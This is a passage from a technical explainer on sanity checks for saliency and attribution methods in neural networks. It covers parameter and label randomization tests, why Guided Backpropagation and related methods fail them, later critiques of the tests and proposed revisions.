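Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, separated these factors by keeping the images the same and changing only the rule the network learns. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows some combination of a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box on a black background. They used two simple rules and five complex ones. Under the simplest rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. Under a more complex one, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. Kim and colleagues checked that the networks had learned each rule by testing them on every combination of objects.

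An explanation counted as successful if more than half of the attribution fell on the relevant objects. With simple rules, every explainer passed on average except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. With complex rules, every explainer did worse. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average, and with one exception, no explainer succeeded on every combination of objects for any complex rule. The maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly everything in the image, so a user couldn't have worked out which rule the network used.

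A change in the chance score can't explain the decline. The large box covers 2.4% of the image and the two boxes together cover 2.8%, so a random map would score about the same whether the rule is simple and uses one box or complex and uses both. A benchmark can therefore have thousands of candidates per case and still be too easy if the model relies on only one region.

The benchmark's definition of the correct answer may explain some of the failures. When the large box is present and the small one is absent, the network's answer depends partly on the absence of the small box, but the benchmark counts only the large box as relevant. An explainer that highlights the empty background therefore loses credit, even though Zhou and colleagues argue that empty space can be a legitimate part of an explanation. The definition can't explain all the failures, because the explainers also failed under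 the same rule when both boxes were present.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. Scores fell again, and in the worst cases every explainer scored far below one half, even with simple rules. They suggest treating results on their simple images as a rough upper limit on an explainer's performance in realistic conditions.

XAI-Units reports an exception to this pattern. On the test with features that cancel out, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 for the handcrafted network and 0.061 for networks trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handcrafted network concentrates the cancellation in a few units, where the gradient drops to zero, while a trained network spreads it over many.

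## Testing whether explanations depend on the trained model

An explainer that doesn't use the model can score well even on a large benchmark, as the edge filters did on XAI-TRIS. A more direct check is to change what the model has learned and see whether its explanations change too. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests, which work on ordinary photographs as well as artificial data because they don't require a known correct explanation.

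### The two procedures

The parameter randomization test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones:

1. Run the explainer on the trained model for a set of inputs.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same inputs again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, explain again, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare the explanations from each stage with the originals.

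Randomizing the output layer alone ruins the model's predictions, so an explanation of those predictions should change at this first stage. A variant of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the explanation depends on each layer.

The label randomization test trains a second model:

1. Shuffle the training labels, so that they no longer have any relationship to the inputs.
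2. Train a new network with the same architecture until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right.
3. Explain both networks' outputs on the same test inputs, and compare.

The second network can reach 95% only by memorizing its training examples, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If someone shuffled the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, they could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. (A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' draft was not fully convinced, because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize one.)

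Adebayo and colleagues ran their experiments on photographs with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of test images. They randomized it in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The small networks scored 99.2% and 98.7% on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on these small networks.

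### Measuring how much a map has changed

The comparison used four measures of similarity between two maps. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels in each map and correlate the ranks. One ranks pixels by their signed attributions, and the other by the absolute values.

Whether attributions are compared with or without their signs can greatly change the rank correlation. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The absolute values haven't changed, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed attributions have a rank correlation of only 0.2, because two pixels have switched between counting for the class and counting against it.

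The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here five pixels wide. The last measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which brightness changes within each block of 16 by 16 pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero. Two maps of the same photograph could easily score higher than this, because they may share some outlines and smooth areas, which noise lacks.

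### What changed and what stayed the same

| Explainer | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered regions |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still marked most of the digit as positive |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |

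Guided Backpropagation failed most clearly. On Inception v3, its maps kept their appearance through all 17 stages, and they hardly changed when only one layer was random. For a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, its map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights, so a doctor looking at the second map would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

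Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also showed no change, but this result is less certain. A reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in Adebayo and colleagues' draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. Grad-CAM gave some areas zero weight, so those areas should have been blank in the Guided Grad-CAM maps.

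For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on how similarity is measured. The outline of a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity also indicated that the maps remained similar. The correlation of signed values, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A user who looks at maps of absolute values would therefore see little difference between a trained network and a partly randomized one, even though the attributions had changed substantially.

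The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. It counts as one of the explainers that passed, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed near the top of the range, close to Guided Backpropagation's. Grad-CAM's coarse maps vary little within a five-pixel window, which may explain the high SSIM.

### Why the input shows through

A linear model shows why multiplying by the input has this effect. If the output is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient is just the list of weights $w$. Replacing the weights with random numbers turns the gradient map into noise, so the gradient passes the test. Integrated Gradients gives

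$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. With random weights, this is a noisy copy of the difference between the input and the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero, whatever its weight.

(Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, because their integral contains an extra factor. The attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and half of each would add up to only half of that. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since halving every attribution leaves the ranking unchanged.)

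Deep networks are not linear, but their gradients often look like noise, so the input can still dominate when it is multiplied by the gradient. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradients with random numbers. They multiplied the same input by two unrelated sets of these numbers and measured how similar the products were. On ImageNet photographs, the input dominated the result.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simple image. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels are white, the rest are zero, and the gradients are random. Both products are zero at the same pixels, which tie for last place when the signs are removed. The expected rank correlation of the absolute values is

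$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}$$

If a fifth of the pixels are white, roughly as in a handwritten digit, the expected correlation of absolute values is 0.98, even though the two sets of gradients are unrelated. The expected signed correlation is zero. On images like these, a high correlation of absolute values is almost no evidence of whether a product of input and gradient depends on the model.

If every pixel is white, the formula gives zero, because a uniform input has no pattern that could appear in the map. Photographs fall somewhere in between. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' draft thought the underlying problem was that these explainers treat zero as special. That makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no pen stroke, but in a photograph there is no obvious reason to treat black differently from white or grey.

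### Edges from random weights

The plain gradient can also reveal the structure of an image when the weights are random. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one such filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that adds up the results. In one dimension, with a filter $(w_{-1}, w_0, w_1)$, the gradient at pixel $j$ is

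$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{j-k}\, w_k$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the weighted sum at position $i$ is positive and 0 if the ReLU has set it to zero.

The table shows the arbitrary filter $(-1, 0.5, 1)$ applied to a row of pixels that goes from bright to dark. The row continues past each end at that end's brightness.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
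| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 0.5 in both flat areas, although one is five times as bright as the other. It differs only around the edge, where the ReLU has set two positions to zero. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. This filter would miss an edge from dark to bright, because every weighted sum would then be positive, but a real network has many filters and would probably detect both kinds of edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

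This helps explain why some saliency maps look so much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since people would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of a bird. A viewer who sees those edges highlighted may take this as evidence about the classifier, even though an edge detector would highlight the same edges. The resemblance doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because convolutional networks do use edges.

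### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a more specific account of Guided Backpropagation. The analysis starts with a network that has one convolutional layer with many random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores.

The gradient map for a class score is the sum of the active units' filters, each placed at the position of the unit's image patch and multiplied by the unit's weight in the class score. Since these weights are random, about half are negative, so the contributions largely cancel and leave noise.

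Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so every active filter now counts positively. A filter $w$ is active on a patch $y$ only if $w \cdot y$ is positive, which means that it points at least slightly in the same direction as the patch. When we average over many such filters, their other components cancel and the shared direction remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

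Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average filter is a rescaled copy of the patch. Adding up these copies from all positions approximately reproduces the image, whichever class the user asked about.

The averaging works well because the patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. They also tried a network without convolution, where every unit takes the whole image as input. Even with 70,000 units, its Guided Backpropagation maps were less clear than those of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

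In a trained network, Guided Backpropagation copies only part of the photograph. Many trained filters respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and the map looks like a cleaned-up version of the photograph. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that randomizing the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference to the map. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made it blurry, and randomizing the whole network brought back every detail of the photograph, including the background. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends somewhat on learned weights, which qualifies the finding of no change on Inception v3. But these weights mostly determine which parts of the photograph appear in the map, and those parts are nearly the same for every class.

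Two further experiments support this. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues used both methods to make maps for two randomly chosen classes. On average, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two Guided Backpropagation maps. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same.

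These results come from particular networks and images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

### Explainers that lose information from the top layers

Guided Backpropagation was the best-known failure, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same fault in many related methods. They used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, to test methods that send something other than the ordinary gradient backwards through the network. Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, deconvolution, Excitation Backprop and several versions of LRP all produced maps that were largely independent of the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only method of this type that passed.

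Many of the failures have a common cause. Several of these explainers pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the attributions by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units and uses the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation that starts entirely from the first output unit has attributions of (1, 0), which become (0.7, 0.3) one layer down. Starting from the second unit instead gives (0, 1), which becomes (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the two explanations are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). The starting point now makes almost no difference, so randomizing the layers near the output would hardly affect the map either.

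Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices converges in this way under fairly general conditions, even if the matrices differ. In VGG-16, one version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of both animals.

Negative contributions can prevent the convergence. The basic version of LRP keeps them, and in networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling it is equivalent to gradient times input, which does not converge. A result for "LRP" therefore means little unless the study says which version it used. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

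### The test in recent studies

Researchers now use the parameter test as a routine check. In *FedXCrop*, Saini, Manikandan and Omana (2026) trained networks to recognize crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They applied the test to a model with 99% accuracy, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original maps and the maps after randomization. The randomization is cumulative from top to bottom.

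| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (output layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Remaining blocks (whole network) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects low-level image structure instead of what the classifier learned. The first two rows show that the map hardly depends on the classifier. But the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.32 once blocks 14 to 17 are random, so most of the similarity came from learned features, not the image alone. The trained blocks probably still respond to the same parts of the leaf when the classifier is random. Saini and colleagues' version of SmoothGrad also averages absolute gradients, which removes the gradients' signs, and these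 might have revealed a change.

In the same study, the brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But lesions stand out in colour and texture, so a method that responds to the image could find them without relying on the classifier's training. Saini and colleagues make the same point and advise against showing SmoothGrad maps to practitioners as evidence of what the model learned.

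Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ran the test on SEAMS, a new explainer that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output and marks them with a mask. These masks can resemble the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomized every weight in a network and ran the search again on 100 ImageNet photographs. The new masks had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals, which the researchers take as evidence that SEAMS depends on the learned weights.

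A correlation of 0.28 is hard to interpret alone, but other experiments in the same paper provide values for comparison. The ranges cover different networks and different choices of which output to preserve.

| Masks compared | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, search repeated | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Two trained networks with different architectures | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
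| Trained network and randomized network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Randomizing the weights changes the masks far more than repeating the search does, so SEAMS depends on the model. However, a trained network's masks correlate about as strongly with a randomized network's masks as with another trained network's. Some of the agreement between trained networks may therefore come from the photographs or from how SEAMS searches, rather than from anything both networks have learned.

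Intersection over union does separate the two cases. It is 0.12 to 0.13 between masks from two trained networks and 0.04 between masks from a trained and a randomized network. The masks cover between 1% and 11% of the image on average. Two randomly placed masks that each cover 8% of the image would have an intersection over union of about 0.04.

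## Interpreting a pass or a failure on a randomization test

An explainer that assigns attributions at random passes the parameter randomization test, because its maps for the trained and randomized networks are unrelated and the test counts low similarity as a pass. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random attributions get close to the best possible score. They also argued that a good explainer can score poorly, because randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact.

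### Why random noise passes

The proof starts from the formula for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$L \cdot \frac{C + 2c}{C + v_A + v_B}$$

where $L$ compares the patches' average attributions and is never more than 1, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two patches, $c$ is the covariance between them, and $C$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues hold the averages fixed and assume that the covariance isn't negative. The covariance appears only at the top of the fraction, so the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Since $L$ is at most 1, the lowest value is at most

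$$\frac{C}{C + v_A + v_B}$$

Suppose both maps contain uniform random noise between 0 and 1. Each variance is then 1/12, and with the usual $C$ of 0.0009 for this range, the bound is about 0.005. SSIM could fall below zero if the covariance were negative, but noise would still score very close to zero.

Other measures have the same weakness. The expected rank correlation between two unrelated rankings is zero. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between two maps, after scaling each so that its average squared attribution is 1. For unrelated maps with averages near zero, this difference is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments, but either strong dependence on the weights or very noisy explanations could produce that score.

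A simple control is to run the explainer twice on the same trained network, as Trędowicz and colleagues did with SEAMS. If the explainer produces a new random map on each run, its two maps of the trained network will differ as much as its maps of the trained and randomized networks do. If the repeated maps agree and the randomized network's map differs, the change in weights must have caused the difference.

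An explainer that produces noise can still pass both checks if the noise depends on the weights, for example if it seeds a random-number generator with the sum of all the weights. Like the digit-picker in the loan example, it gives the same answer on every run with one network but usually a different one after randomization. Changing a single weight very slightly would expose it, because the map would change completely while the predictions stayed almost the same.

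The gradient is always the same for a given network and image, so repeating the run doesn't show how noisy it is. Some of the low similarity between gradients before and after randomization may come from the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is meant to average out.

### What randomizing the top layers leaves intact

The standard test starts at the output and works down, so at most stages the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

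$$f(x, \theta) = g(\phi(x), \theta)$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A correct explanation should therefore give that pixel an attribution of zero both before and after randomization, and this makes the two maps more similar.

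They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping everything up to layer 12, randomizing the rest with five different seeds, and using LRP to explain the score for the true class. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while grass and the surface of a lake received little attribution in either case. The grass and the lake already had little influence on the output of layer 12.

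A second argument concerns the regions that stay prominent. Suppose a unit with random weights receives a group of large activations and a group of small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

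where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the sizes of the two groups. With $K = 10$ and equal groups, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers therefore tend to dominate the output even when the layers above are random. The proof covers only a single unit, but the VGG-16 maps suggest that something similar happens in a whole network.

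Skip connections preserve even more. These are links that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, a network with many such links, and compared its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated. Locally, the network behaves like a sum,

$$f(x, \theta) \approx A(x, \theta) + B(x)$$

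in which only $A$ depends on the random weights. When they split the LRP explanation in the same way, the part that travelled through the skip connection hardly changed, and it was the larger part. An explainer that produced a completely different map would have misrepresented a network whose output had changed only partly.

These arguments don't cover every failure. An explanation of a class score should still change somewhere when the output layer is random, even if the blank areas stay blank. And the Guided Backpropagation maps for Inception v3 stayed similar to the originals through the last stage of the test, when no trained lower layers were left to account for the similarity.

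### Explainers that fail one test and do well on another

Binder and colleagues tried to explain why Guided Backpropagation does badly on randomization tests but did well when they covered the regions it ranked highest. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the 30 patches with the highest average attribution and replaced them one by one with blurred copies. The network's confidence fell faster with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

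Several of the paper's authors helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in defending it. But Zimmermann and Loho (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Hidden Monotonicity*. They replaced up to 20% of the pixels in each of 566 test images with the image mean, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. The table shows the area under the curve of the drop in the class score, where higher is better.

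| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.302 | 1.757 |
| LRP | 2.255 | 1.737 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.851 | 1.226 |
| Random | 1.585 | 1.067 |

On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation beats the random ranking by more than twice as much as Integrated Gradients does. Tuning may explain part of this difference, since Zimmermann and Loho used 50 separate images to choose the layer at which they computed the Guided Backpropagation and LRP maps.

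Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering parts of an image creates unrealistic inputs and that the result depends on how they cover those parts. They argue that, unlike a randomization test, such a test at least examines the trained network that people will use.

Doing well on an occlusion test doesn't prove that an explainer depends on the model, though. Blurring the outlines of the main object would lower almost any classifier's performance, so a map that traces those outlines could score well. Binder and colleagues could have tested this with an edge filter, but they didn't include one in their comparison.

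The two sets of results are compatible if Guided Backpropagation finds regions that matter to most classifiers but reveals little about why a network chose one class over another. Nie and colleagues found that its maps hardly differ between classes. They compared the maps on a trained network, so the objections to randomizing the top layers don't apply.

### When the task makes the maps look alike

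The choice of test images can also make an explainer look worse than it is. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network will also react to it. Even a perfect explainer might therefore produce similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images appear in the test.

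Their solution is to consider several tasks that could include the same image $x$. They define the effect of training on the explanation as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big] \cdot \Pr(t \mid x)$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is a special case that uses only natural tasks. If an explainer ignores the model, every difference in the sum is zero, so a clear difference on any one task shows that it depends on the model at least some of the time.

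In one experiment, half of the MNIST digits, chosen at random, had their bottom halves deleted, and a network was trained to recognize which images were incomplete. For a complete digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map looked clearly different from a random network's.

In another experiment, each image contained a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify which shape was added, if any, and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation and gradient maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to identify, and looked different from a random network's maps.

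A test with photographs used ten ImageNet classes, divided into two groups of five. Each new image placed a photograph from the first group next to one from the second, in random order, and the label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A pair showing an espresso and a baboon, for example, was labeled "espresso". A ResNet-18 was trained on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the example shown, both explainers highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet images.

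This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. It also fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that trained filters affect which parts of a photograph appear in the map. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and tested only two explainers. Their results also don't help a developer who works with ordinary photographs of a single object. If the maps of a trained and a random network look the same on those photographs, the developer can't use them to tell whether the network has learned anything, regardless of whether the explainer or the task causes the similarity.

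Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the revised test gives no reason to prefer one explainer over the other, since both pass it. They suspect that the requirement is too weak to separate most explainers.

### Signs, black pixels and other kinds of data

The earliest objection was about how researchers compare the maps. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an early version of their study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. They suggested that low-level features dominate these explanations, and that a network's architecture largely shapes these features even without training.

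Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent Integrated Gradients, explained its results differently. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels all get an attribution of zero, and those ties alone are enough to push the rank correlation of absolute values close to 1.

They repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and compared the maps in three ways:

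| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The 0.4 correlation comes from multiplying by the input. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the average correlation on non-black pixels was 0.424. So the maps from the trained and randomized networks were about as similar as two maps made by multiplying the same image by random numbers.

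As Sundararajan and Taly randomized more layers, the total of the attributions approached zero. Rescaling the maps for display hid this change, because stretching every map to the full range of brightness made a map with a tiny total look as strong as the original.

The objection to the numbers is sound, and Adebayo and colleagues reported signed correlations in their later paper. But leaving out black pixels also hides a limitation of Integrated Gradients, which can't mark those pixels as important when the baseline is black. Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown the method to be trustworthy, and agree that designers need to display attributions more carefully.

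In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the input directly by running Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. On an Inception image network with randomized layers, the SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication. They advise users to compare both versions to see how much of the map's structure comes from the input.

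Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tested BERT, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the new and original explanations was close to zero, with or without multiplying by the input. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the attributions over each list to get one value per word. Positive and negative attributions partly cancel in this sum, so multiplying by the input has little visible effect.

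Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that explanations for text are more sensitive to the model's weights than explanations for images. Some of this difference probably arises because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation, it was close to zero for both. The experiments were also small, with at most ten examples of each kind.

Integrated Gradients also passed on a very different kind of data in October 2026. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting graph neural networks that forecast weather and ocean conditions. They tested the explanations of a weather model's forecasts for Hurricane Laura, which struck the United States in 2020. They randomized all the weights at once, with five seeds, and compared the random networks' explanations with the trained network's and with each other.

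The random networks share an architecture and an input, so some similarity between their explanations is expected. The trained network's explanation was always less similar to the random networks' explanations than those were to each other, which is evidence that the learned weights affect it. Results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input also did well. Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation because most attributions were close to zero, and ties or near-ties between them would have inflated a rank correlation.

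The attribution maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the input, but variables with large input values tended to rank higher. To check whether the explainer was just ranking inputs by size, Lucatelli and colleagues removed each of the model's 166 input fields in turn. A field is one weather variable at one time, such as temperature at a certain altitude six hours earlier. The resulting changes in the forecast matched the attributions better than they matched the field sizes.

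The baseline may help explain why Integrated Gradients did better here than on MNIST. Lucatelli and colleagues used the long-term average of each weather variable as the baseline. Actual weather rarely matches that average exactly, so it doesn't produce large areas of zero attribution as MNIST's black pixels do.

### Three changes to the test

The critics accept the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't contradict it, and so do Yona and Greenfeld. They dispute the original test's assumptions about how much an explanation should change and whether a bigger change is better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects an explanation, not to rank the explainers that pass.

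Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two of them had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. One change, which Binder and colleagues had suggested, is to randomize the layers from the bottom up, starting nearest the input. This destroys the low-level features that would otherwise survive until the last stages of randomization.

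On ImageNet, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, as soon as Hedström and colleagues randomized one layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom. But SSIM fell faster when they worked from the bottom up, and the explainers differed less. The explanations from Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, but changed clearly when the order was bottom-up.

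However, an explainer could pass a bottom-up test without depending on the output layer at all. Sixt and colleagues found that many explainers lose information from the layers near the output, which determine the class. The maps from such an explainer would still change when the lowest layer becomes random. A user who wants to know why a network chose one class over another would still need the top-down test, or a comparison of maps for different classes.

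A second change reduces the influence of noise. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, explains each noisy copy with both networks, and compares the averages:

$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's explanation of noisy copy $i$, $\hat{e}_i$ is the randomized network's explanation of the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

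Averaging made the gradient-based explanations considerably more similar across networks, while those of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. This supports the claim that noise had been helping the gradient methods. However, the largest SSIM gap between explainers fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind explains only about a tenth of the gap.

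The averaged test also evaluates a different explanation from the one users see. SmoothGrad works by averaging the gradient over noisy inputs, so the revised test of the gradient is a test of SmoothGrad. A random explainer can still pass the averaged test, because two averages of unrelated noise have a rank correlation of about zero.

The third change avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is, using the entropy of its attributions. To calculate this, divide the range of attributions into $B$ equal bins and let $p_i$ be the share of pixels that fall into bin $i$. The entropy is

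$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero if all pixels fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing every weight:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose a map has four pixels, and the trained network's attributions are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Three pixels share a bin, so the entropy is 0.56 with natural logarithms. If the randomized network's attributions fall into four different bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is $(1.39 - 0.56)/0.56 \approx 1.5$. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more disordered because the random network's output is more disordered.

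A random explainer should score about zero, since noise is equally complex for both networks. This is a clear improvement on measures where noise gets nearly the best possible score. But the entropy doesn't depend on where the attributions are. If the randomized network's attributions were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the explanation would point to a different pixel, but its entropy would be the same, so the score would be zero. An explainer could therefore score zero even when it responds correctly to a change in the model.

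Hedström and colleagues used the entropy test to compare ten explainers and a random baseline on four combinations of network and data. No explainer was best on all four. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. The random baseline ranked lower than it had under the original test, but in some cases LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

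A check of the tests themselves measured whether their scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The tests rated between 0.52 and 0.74 on this check, where 1 is ideal. One of the two revised tests rated highest in all 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Choosing a similarity measure

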